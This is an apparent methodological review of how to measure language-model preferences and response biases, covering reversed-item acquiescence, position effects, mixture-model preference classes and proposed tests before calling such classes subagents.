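Early tests did not support the idea that language models learn human response styles from human text. If models did, researchers could correct their answers in much the same way as people's. *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed Pew Research Center opinion questions in five ways known to affect people, such as beginning a neutral question with "Wouldn't you agree", reversing the order of the answers, or adding a "don't know" option. It also made three changes that should not affect people, such as adding typos and swapping letters. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version of each question 50 times.

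No model showed the human pattern for all five biases, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typos or scrambled letters. The largest Llama 2 base model was the most similar to people, but these supposedly harmless changes still affected it on three of the five sets of questions. Models trained further on human feedback reacted less to the changes that influence people and more to the ones that don't.

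These models are several generations old, and Tjuatja and colleagues took the expected human behaviour from earlier studies instead of asking people the same questions. The results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful, because a shift in the human direction is weak evidence of a human-like style if a few typos can also produce a shift.

For *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran more than 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. They used questions from the World Values Survey and changed the questions or answer options in ten ways. All nine models favoured the last answer on the list. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrases and combinations of changes still affected every model.

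Despite the title, this bias is the opposite of the usual human one in written surveys, where people tend to favour answers near the top. It does not seem to hold for language models in general either, since GPT-4 favoured the first option in Brucks and Toubia's similarity task. Correcting a model's answers as if it had the usual human bias could therefore make them worse.

### Response bias in 56 models

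Meyer and colleagues applied the logic of reversed items on a much larger scale. They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models, 46 open and ten proprietary, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a fresh context at a temperature of zero.

For each respondent, they averaged the answers to the ordinary items and, separately, the answers to the reversed items. Their formula implies that, across respondents, the covariance of the two averages equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If respondents differ mainly in neuroticism, those who agree that they worry will disagree that they keep their cool, and the correlation will be negative. If respondents differ mainly in how readily they agree, the correlation will be positive.

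| Correlation between ordinary and reversed items | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 |

Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stay between 0.55 and 0.74 when those models are excluded. Adding one to the correlation and halving the result gives the share of bias in the combined variance of trait and bias. This share is 81–90% across all the models and 9–16% for people. On a questionnaire without reversed items, models' scores would correlate at only 0.39 with the trait if the share were 85%, compared with 0.94 for people at a share of 12% (own arithmetic, ignoring noise). Classes fitted to such scores would mostly separate models that give high numbers from models that give low ones.

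The same bias makes models look consistent. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that the average correlation between a model's answers to different items depended almost entirely on the share of reversed items (r = −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people). The usual reliability measure was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items, which would normally indicate a coherent trait, but it fell below zero on balanced instruments. This was true of choice tasks as well as questionnaires. For instance, a model that always answers "B" looks consistently fond of risk if "B" is always the riskier lottery.

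There are two reasons not to conclude from this that models have no traits. First, the shares compare differences between models, so if developers had trained all 56 to be equally calm, the variance of that trait would be close to zero and bias would account for almost all the differences. Meyer and colleagues found most models near the midpoint of each trait, which makes such uniform training a less likely explanation but could also mean that statements like "I like to go to parties" don't suit language models. Second, a model that recognised the topic of a statement but missed its direction would also appear biased, like the careless person who answers 5 to everything. Restricting the analysis to reversed items without negation hardly changed the results, so trouble with words such as "not" is not the main cause.

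Newer and larger models are somewhat less biased, although size made little difference among the open models. The proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open ones and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure understates how biased individuals are, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels many individual habits. The proprietary models were about as biased as a typical individual on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as biased on openness and extraversion.

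### Differences between models that are not just bias

Response bias doesn't explain everything that distinguishes one model from another. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models with 14 to 235 billion parameters to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how pleasant, concrete or moral they are. With five repetitions at a temperature of 1, this produced 74.9 million ratings. They divided each rating into

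rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The word term is the part of a word's rating that all the models share. The model term is a response bias, since it moves all of a model's ratings up or down. The interaction between model and word, which Kriegmair and Wulff call individuality, shows where a model rates a particular word differently from the other models after accounting for the first two terms.

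Individuality accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for associations with gender. In simulated data without any interaction, the figure stayed below 0.033%. A model's deviations on one property were also 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 properties than from those of other models.

Extreme responding could be part of this individuality. A model that stretches the scale rates pleasant words higher and unpleasant words lower, which counts as an interaction because the model term captures only a constant shift. The effect is probably modest. Agreement about the words explains 32.1% of the variance, so if stretching had a standard deviation of 20% between models, it would add only 1.3 percentage points. Explaining all 16.9 points would take a standard deviation of 73% (own arithmetic).

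Prompt wording is a more serious concern. Every repetition for a property used the same instructions, so the noise term covers only random sampling. If one model reacts unusually to a particular combination of instructions and word, the analysis will count that reaction as individuality. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the models rate words in context.

The same division could help study classes within one model, with sessions in place of models. A session that favours the first slot when the option order is shuffled would show only a position effect. Several preference orderings would require an interaction between session and option, with some sessions reliably favouring options that others reject. Kriegmair and Wulff compared different models, so their 16.9% doesn't measure this interaction within one model.

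### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Swapping the options separates a model's position bias from its preference, just as Meyer and colleagues use ordinary and reversed items to separate bias from trait. The analyst takes the model's log-odds of choosing the first slot in each order; half their sum is the position bias, and half their difference is the preference. As in survey responses, scale is also confounded with taste in language-model choices, where temperature is a known cause.

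Survey researchers assume that a response style belongs to the respondent, and of their assumptions, this one fails most clearly for language models. People who choose extreme answers on one personality scale tend to do so on the next, so researchers can estimate the habit from some questions and correct for it in others. A language model's bias can depend on the question and the software, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 in the experiments by Won and colleagues. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable within one questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and tasks. A style factor estimated on personality items would therefore be a poor correction for moral dilemmas.

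This difference between people and models is one of degree, because human carelessness also varies with the survey and the platform, as Uglanova and colleagues note. But a person who switches to another survey website keeps the same opinions, whereas a different client may add instructions that change both the model's bias and its preferences.

Excluding careless respondents doesn't carry over well to language models either. A survey researcher can remove careless people and keep attentive ones, whose answers are unaffected. Separate calls to one model can't be divided into careless and attentive respondents. Dropping the replies that look careless would remove more answers from some pairs than from others, causing the same distortions as dropping refusals.

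Language models are also easier to retest than people, because researchers can rerun them from the same state. People remember the first version of a question, so psychologists have to write a new, reversed statement and hope that it measures the same thing. With a language model, researchers can repeat a prompt and change only the order of the options, or only the client. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compares each model's answers across repeated administrations and between Chinese and English. Repeatable answers are not enough to identify a preference, though, since a model that always answers "B" also gives repeatable answers.

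## Tests a class must pass before it is called a subagent

Language models are easy to rerun, so researchers can check separately for each artifact that might have produced a class. The six tests below are in the order a study would use them. A class that passes all six is a stable pattern in the model's choices. Calling it a subagent is a further claim that needs evidence from outside the survey.

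### Recording every draw

Researchers cannot run any of the later tests with only a table of total wins. For each reply, they need to store the slot and label of both options, the wording, the system prompt, the temperature, the session and the full text, even if it is a refusal. They should also note the client, the prompt language and the date.

These details can change the choices. When Won and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.8 from Claude Code to the direct interface, its choice rates shifted by 0.31 on average, and the favoured option changed in four of the 18 dilemmas. The model reasoned on 562 of 720 draws when prompted in English but on only 150 of 717 when prompted in Korean. A provider can also change a model without renaming it. In a run of the Korean condition eight days earlier, Won and colleagues found reasoning on 127 of 720 draws, so the model probably changed little in between,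 but this comparison covers only one aspect of its behaviour.

Analysis can't remove the effect of a condition that never varied, however good the records are. For example, if every call went through the same client, the client's influence is part of every score.

### One ordering with artifacts as the rival model

A mixture usually competes with a plain Bradley–Terry model, which makes no allowance for artifacts, so almost any distortion of the win rates counts in favour of extra classes. A fairer rival has one ordering plus the known artifacts:

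log-odds of i over j = scale × (score gap + slot term + pair-specific order term + wording term)

The slot term is +b if i comes first and −b if it comes second. The pair-specific order term changes sign the same way, but its size varies by pair, so the bias can be strong on some pairs and absent on others. The wording term is how much a wording raises i's score minus how much it raises j's. For a one-letter reply, the scale is 1/T at temperature T. Labels need their own similar term if the experimenter varies them separately from the slots.

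Refusals are a third outcome with a separate equation, in which the probability of refusing depends on the pair of options, the wording and the system prompt. The formula above then covers only replies that choose an option.

The 1,225 pair-specific terms for 50 options cannot fit every pattern of choices if the study shows every pair in both orders. Both order terms change sign when the options swap places, so they cancel when the analyst averages the two log-odds. Under a single wording, that average is the scale times the difference between the two options' scores. For any three options A, B and C, the average for A over B plus the average for B over C must therefore equal the average for A over C.

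Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the gap between two scores gives the log-odds of choosing the higher one. The only artifact is an order effect on the pair A and C, which adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever comes first. A then beats C 99.3% of the time when A comes first and 26.9% of the time when C does. The pooled rate is 63%, below the 73% for A over B and for B over C, so the pooled table violates strong stochastic transitivity. But the log-odds of A over C in the two orders are 5 and −1, and their average of 2 equals the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C (own arithmetic). A single ordering therefore fits the data perfectly once the order effect is included. If the average had been 0.5, no order effect of this kind could have explained the violation.

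The method works poorly for strongly locked pairs. A true win rate of 99.3% produces 100 wins in 100 replies about half the time, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. Analysts can assume that the pair-specific terms come from a common distribution, which pulls poorly measured terms towards zero, but a fully locked pair still gives almost no information about the scores.

The rival to a mixture is a single preference ordering plus a term for the effect of wording. If that term can shift the score of every option freely for each wording, the rival contains one ordering per wording. It then differs from a mixture mainly in that the analyst knows from the prompt which ordering applies. If this version beat the mixture, that would show that the orderings depend on the prompts, not that the language model has only one. Restricting the wording term to a few features of the options, such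 as age or profession, keeps the rival closer to a single ordering.

The rival model should also allow some options to be noisier than others, as Mazeika and colleagues' model does, so that one uncertain option doesn't add a class.

### How many classes would the rival produce?

After fitting the rival, the researcher can simulate replies from it and count the classes that a mixture model finds in them. Two hypothetical language models with the same pooled win rates show why this is useful.

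| | One ordering, with a lock on one pair | Three orderings, no position bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2, in either order | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 over 3, in either order | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 over 3, with 1 first | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 over 3, with 3 first | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 over 3, pooled | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A mixture of the rankings 123, 231 and 312, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, reproduces the pooled rates of both models. For the model with the lock, fitting the rival to the unpooled replies gives one ordering and a very large order term on the pair 1 and 3. Data simulated from this fit have nearly the same pooled rates as the original data, so fitting the mixture to them gives the same three classes. Since a single ordering with this lock would produce these classes, they are not evidence of several orderings.

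For the other model, the order of the options makes no difference, so the order terms are close to zero. The rival explanation, one ordering with order effects, then reduces to a Bradley–Terry model with rates of about 0.585, 0.585 and 0.665. With 100 replies per pair, twice the loss in log-likelihood is about 35 on the real table. In tables simulated from the rival, this figure exceeds 4 only about one time in 20 (own arithmetic), so the rival does not explain the data.

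In a full study, the procedure would be:

1. Fit the rival to all the recorded replies.
2. Simulate a new set of replies from the fitted rival, with the same number for each pair, order, wording and temperature, and drop refusals if the original analysis dropped them.
3. Fit the mixture to the simulated replies, using the original prior, maximum number of classes and counting rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 199 simulated sets.
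5. Compare the number of classes in the real data with the 199 simulated numbers.

Suppose the mixture finds 3.9 effective classes in the real data, and 47 of the 199 simulated sets give at least 3.9. The p-value is (47 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.24, so one ordering with artifacts would often produce this many classes. If none of the simulated sets reached 3.9, the p-value would be 0.005.

The simulations need a lot of computing time, but not a prohibitive amount. Chawla and colleagues reserved 32 to 96 processor-hours for each of their main fits, so 199 simulations could take up to about 19,000 processor-hours for one model on one task. Nineteen simulations are enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. Running 19 for each of the 28 combinations of model and task would take 532 fits, fewer than Chawla and colleagues ran to check their own method.

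A researcher should then add a second class to the rival model, which has one class and includes the artifacts. If this doesn't improve its predictions, the second class explains nothing beyond the artifacts. If the predictions improve, that is evidence only against the included artifacts as a full explanation. A distortion the researcher didn't anticipate, such as a top-p cut-off, could still appear as a class.

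### Predicting conditions the mixture has not seen

A stricter test than holding out pairs leaves out all the replies from one wording, order or temperature and predicts them from the rest.

In an earlier example, A beat B at a rate of 0.9 under one prompt and 0.2 under another. Suppose a study uses several prompts of each kind. A mixture fitted to most of them predicts a rate of 0.55 for any new prompt, which is wrong by 0.35 for either kind. If the ordering instead varies from call to call under every prompt, the rate for the new prompt will also be about 0.55, and the prediction will be right.

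The researcher has to leave out everything that shares the suspected cause. Two of the four prompts in the joke experiment describe a comedian. If the researcher leaves out only one, the other still supplies a "comedian" class, and the mixture may predict well for the wrong reason.

When earlier answers stay visible, answers within a session are not independent, so the researcher has to hold out whole sessions. But this is a weak test of whether a class is false, because classes caused by option order or by copying earlier answers reappear in new sessions. The researcher also has to hold out one of the two option orders entirely and use a separate test for copying.

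Trhlik and colleagues have released their 1.2 million choices, with the writing task and reasoning text for each, so other researchers could already run some tests of this kind. For example, they could fit classes to the choices from four of the five contexts and check how well those classes predict choices in the fifth. Poor predictions would show that the classes depend on context, but not whether that dependence is an artifact.

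### Questions that should produce no classes

A negative control is a set of questions to which competing values do not apply. Any classes that appear there show what the method finds when no such values exist.

Factual questions are one control, and Chawla and colleagues found about as many classes in them as in jokes and moral dilemmas. Identical options are a cleaner control. If both options are "a male executive", the score gap is zero, and any preference for one copy is a bias towards a slot or a label. An experimenter could also enter five copies of the same description as five options. If a mixture model fitted to the choices then has classes that rank the copies differently, the labels, the order or some other part of the procedure must have caused the difference. The copies may need slight rewording if the language model refuses to choose between two identical people.

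Invented words can serve as options too. A choice between "dax" and "wug" measures the influence of letters and sounds, which could also affect choices between real names. The choice may still reflect some weak preferences, since a model can have associations even with invented words.

Finding no bias on questions with identical options doesn't guarantee that there is none on moral dilemmas. In experiments by Won and colleagues, the same model was locked on some dilemmas and not on others, so a bias measured on identical options may underestimate or overestimate the bias on a real pair.

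Controls can also use questions with an obvious answer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) checked whether the utilities they had fitted to seven models rose with the number of people or animals saved, and found an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Running the same check on each class separately would show whether the class makes sense as a set of values. A class whose utilities rank saving one giant panda above saving 60 is more likely to reflect confusion.

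### Several questions per session, and branches from one state

Win rates from separate calls cannot show whether a single preference ordering determines several answers. To test this, a researcher has to ask several questions in the same session and then rule out the possibility that the model copied its earlier answers.

Suppose each session contains two questions, A or B and C or D. One model has two equally common classes. In the first class, it chooses A 90% of the time and C 90% of the time. In the second, it chooses B and D at the same rates. Its two answers match (A with C, or B with D) in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of sessions. Another model has no preferences. It answers the first question at random, then gives a matching second answer 82% of the time to stay consistent. Both models produce the same distribution of answers, so these data cannot distinguish them.

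Branching tests whether two answers match because the class was already settled or because the model copied its first answer. The experimenter lets the model write a short passage, saves the conversation, and starts two independent continuations from it, one asking about A and B and the other about C and D. Neither continuation contains the other's answer, so the model cannot copy it. The answers still match 82% of the time if the passage has already settled the class, but only 50% of the time if the match came from copying. Fifty saved conversations would give a standard error of about 0.07 (own arithmetic), small enough to distinguish the two rates.

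The branches need to start from a passage of text because branches from an empty conversation are just fresh calls. The passage could be the model's opening thoughts about the survey as a whole, as long as it doesn't discuss the options. The experimenter can then edit it. If replacing one sentence moves all the later answers from one class to the other, the class depends on that sentence.

This would be good evidence that one ordering governs a whole session, but there might be a simpler explanation. If the passage happens to state that the young come first, consistent answers afterwards may only show that the model follows principles already stated in the text, as it would if the experimenter had written the sentence.

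### The number of classes is not the number of subagents

Before a class is called a subagent, its preference ordering should persist across tasks, predict behaviour outside the survey as well as answers within it, and respond to interventions as the class model predicts. Even a class that passes these tests need not correspond to exactly one subagent.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats probability distributions inside a network as subagents and considers two ways of combining them. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of their probabilities, which is the mixture formula. Logarithmic pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the products to sum to one.

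For a choice between two options, logarithmic pooling averages the log-odds. If one subagent has log-odds of 4 in favour of A and an equally weighted one has −2, linear pooling gives A a rate of 55% and logarithmic pooling gives 73%. If every subagent follows a Bradley–Terry model, the logarithmic pool does too, and its scores are the weighted averages of theirs (own arithmetic). Ten such subagents pooled this way would therefore produce a single class. A good fit, whether with one class or five, doesn't show whether there are subagents.

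*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes another arrangement, a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on a shared pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee won't swap either topping for the other, so it keeps whichever it has. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, including those that depend on how the system reached its current state. But because this representation is always available, it is poor evidence that a system contains negotiating parts.

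A mixture of two equally weighted classes would accept each swap half the time, whereas the committee would reject both. An ordinary preference survey cannot distinguish them because it doesn't present either option as the current state. A researcher could add a current state by saying that the car is heading for the executive and asking whether it should swerve and hit the athlete instead, then reversing the two roles. The researcher would also have to vary whether the current option is listed first or second. If it were always listed first, a model that always picks the first option would reject both swaps and look like a committee.

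Wentworth and a co-author later argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such committees have an incentive to merge. In their example, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They can do better by agreeing in advance to waive these vetoes with probabilities that keep the chance of ending up with anchovy the same, but make pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely. Such deals eventually leave the committee with a single complete ordering.

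If both waive their vetoes, the new ranking is pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom, which is neither John's ranking nor David's. A survey taken after the deal would find one class that matches no committee member's ranking. If the random waivers differed between runs, the pooled choices could contain several classes, and some of them would be compromises too.

The merger argument has gaps, several of which Wentworth and his co-author point out. It assumes that the members expect the same future offers, and that they look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. It also assumes the veto rule. An agent with a different rule for incomplete preferences might avoid the loss without merging. Both essays are about idealised agents and provide no evidence about what language models contain.

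### Do fitted utilities motivate a model?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities predict behaviour outside the survey. They asked seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving animals, saving people from different countries, and adopting political policies. For each model and area, they fitted one set of utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

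The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcomes.

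To check that the method could detect a change in quality at all, Zhou and Ackerman ran three further comparisons.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

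Promising a preferred outcome made no clear difference in any of the 28 model–task combinations, whereas appealing for effort improved the texts in 25. Any effect of utility must be small. Only 3,865 of the 8,400 high–low pairs had a winner, so across all pairs the high-utility version would win only about 3 percentage points more often than it lost, even at the upper end of the interval (own calculation).

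Zhou and Ackerman also tested several explanations for the null result. Larger gaps in utility did not lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were also able to write better, since an appeal for effort produced texts that easily beat the ordinary ones, but texts written for a high-utility outcome were no better than the ordinary ones.

However, an incentive works only if the writer believes it is real and thinks effort should depend on it. A model may treat the sponsor as fictional. It may also have learned to write equally well for any legitimate purpose, as a professional translator would. The models wrote worse texts when the promised outcome was harmful, so they processed the promise to some extent. But their training may have taught them to avoid helping harmful causes, which is different from working harder for a preferred one.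 The experiment also provides little evidence about decisions in which the preferred outcome is itself one of the options. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

The null result therefore shows that a ranking can predict choices very accurately and still fail to act as a motive in another task, but it doesn't show that the utilities are meaningless. A class in a mixture has even less support, because its scores come from the same kind of choices and the analyst must also infer the class.

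The experiment did not test classes, because each model had only one set of utilities per area. Two classes with opposite rankings could cancel out in the average. A test for a subagent would use a saved conversation from the branching test to put the model into one class, then promise outcomes that this class ranks high or low. The case for subagents would be much stronger if, in conversations from each class, the quality of the writing followed that class's own ranking.

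### Changing the weight of a class

Reasoning texts and activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer) could provide independent evidence for a class. Chawla and colleagues propose both as ways to validate their classes. The simplest approach is to train a classifier to predict the class of a reply from the reasoning or the activations, and test it on new wordings. Without new wordings, the classifier could succeed by recognising the prompt.

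When the model replies with one letter, two calls with the same prompt have practically the same activations before the answer, so the test makes sense only if the model writes something before it chooses.

Intervening on the model would be more informative. A researcher could find a sentence in the reasoning, or a direction in the activations, that seems to favour class 1, and strengthen it. If the mixture is right and this changes only the weight w of class 1, every win rate must move along the line between its values in the two classes.

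If the first class's weight, w, rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a pair with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in the two classes moves from 0.55 to 0.76, and a pair with rates of 0.3 and 0.7 moves from 0.50 to 0.38 (own arithmetic). With 50 options, the change in w alone has to predict the changes in all 1,225 win rates. A change of scale would instead move all the rates towards one half or away from it. An intervention that makes the model more protective of children would mainly change the rates for pairs that include a child.

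This prediction could fail even if the model has subagents, since a logarithmic pool wouldn't follow the straight line. But if it succeeded on pairs the researcher hadn't used to find the intervention, that success would be hard to explain with position bias or selective refusals.

### When controlling for the prompt removes a real class

The main objection to these tests is that they may control for too much. Suppose a prompt produces a coherent persona with its own ordering of all 50 options. The wording term in the rival model will absorb that ordering, leaving no differences within each prompt to sort into classes, and the analyst will report that the class was an artifact of wording. If the prompt causes the persona and the persona causes the choices, controlling for the prompt removes the effect the researcher wanted to study.

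This objection is much stronger for wordings, system prompts and tasks than for slots and labels, because no sensible set of values depends on whether an option appears first. In the country comparisons by Trhlik and colleagues, the difference in average rank between the Global North and the Global South varied across contexts by 1.9 positions on subjective traits but by 0.4 on factual ones. This result is consistent with a real response to the context, although arbitrary effects of wording could also be smaller on factual questions, where the answers are firmer.

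To tell a persona from an effect of wording, a researcher can vary the character and the form of the prompt separately. For the comedian prompts in the joke experiment, the predictions would be:

| Change to the prompt | If a persona causes the class | If the wording causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same comedian in entirely different words | The ordering stays the same | The ordering changes |
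| Keep the sentences but replace the comedian with a character whose job has nothing to do with humour | The ordering changes | The ordering stays the same |

The replacement character matters because almost any introduction can change a model's choices. For the same reason, Won and colleagues compare personas that express values with a neutral persona rather than with a prompt without an introduction.

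If the ordering persists across several descriptions of the comedian and in another task, such as editing a script, the class is real and should be kept. The researcher should report the number of classes with and without the wording term, since the difference shows how much of the structure depends on the prompt.

Such a persona would still be an ordering that the user selects. It would become a candidate for a subagent if the same ordering also appeared in some sessions with a neutral prompt, or if it still affected the model's choices later in the conversation, once the instruction to play a comedian was gone from the text.
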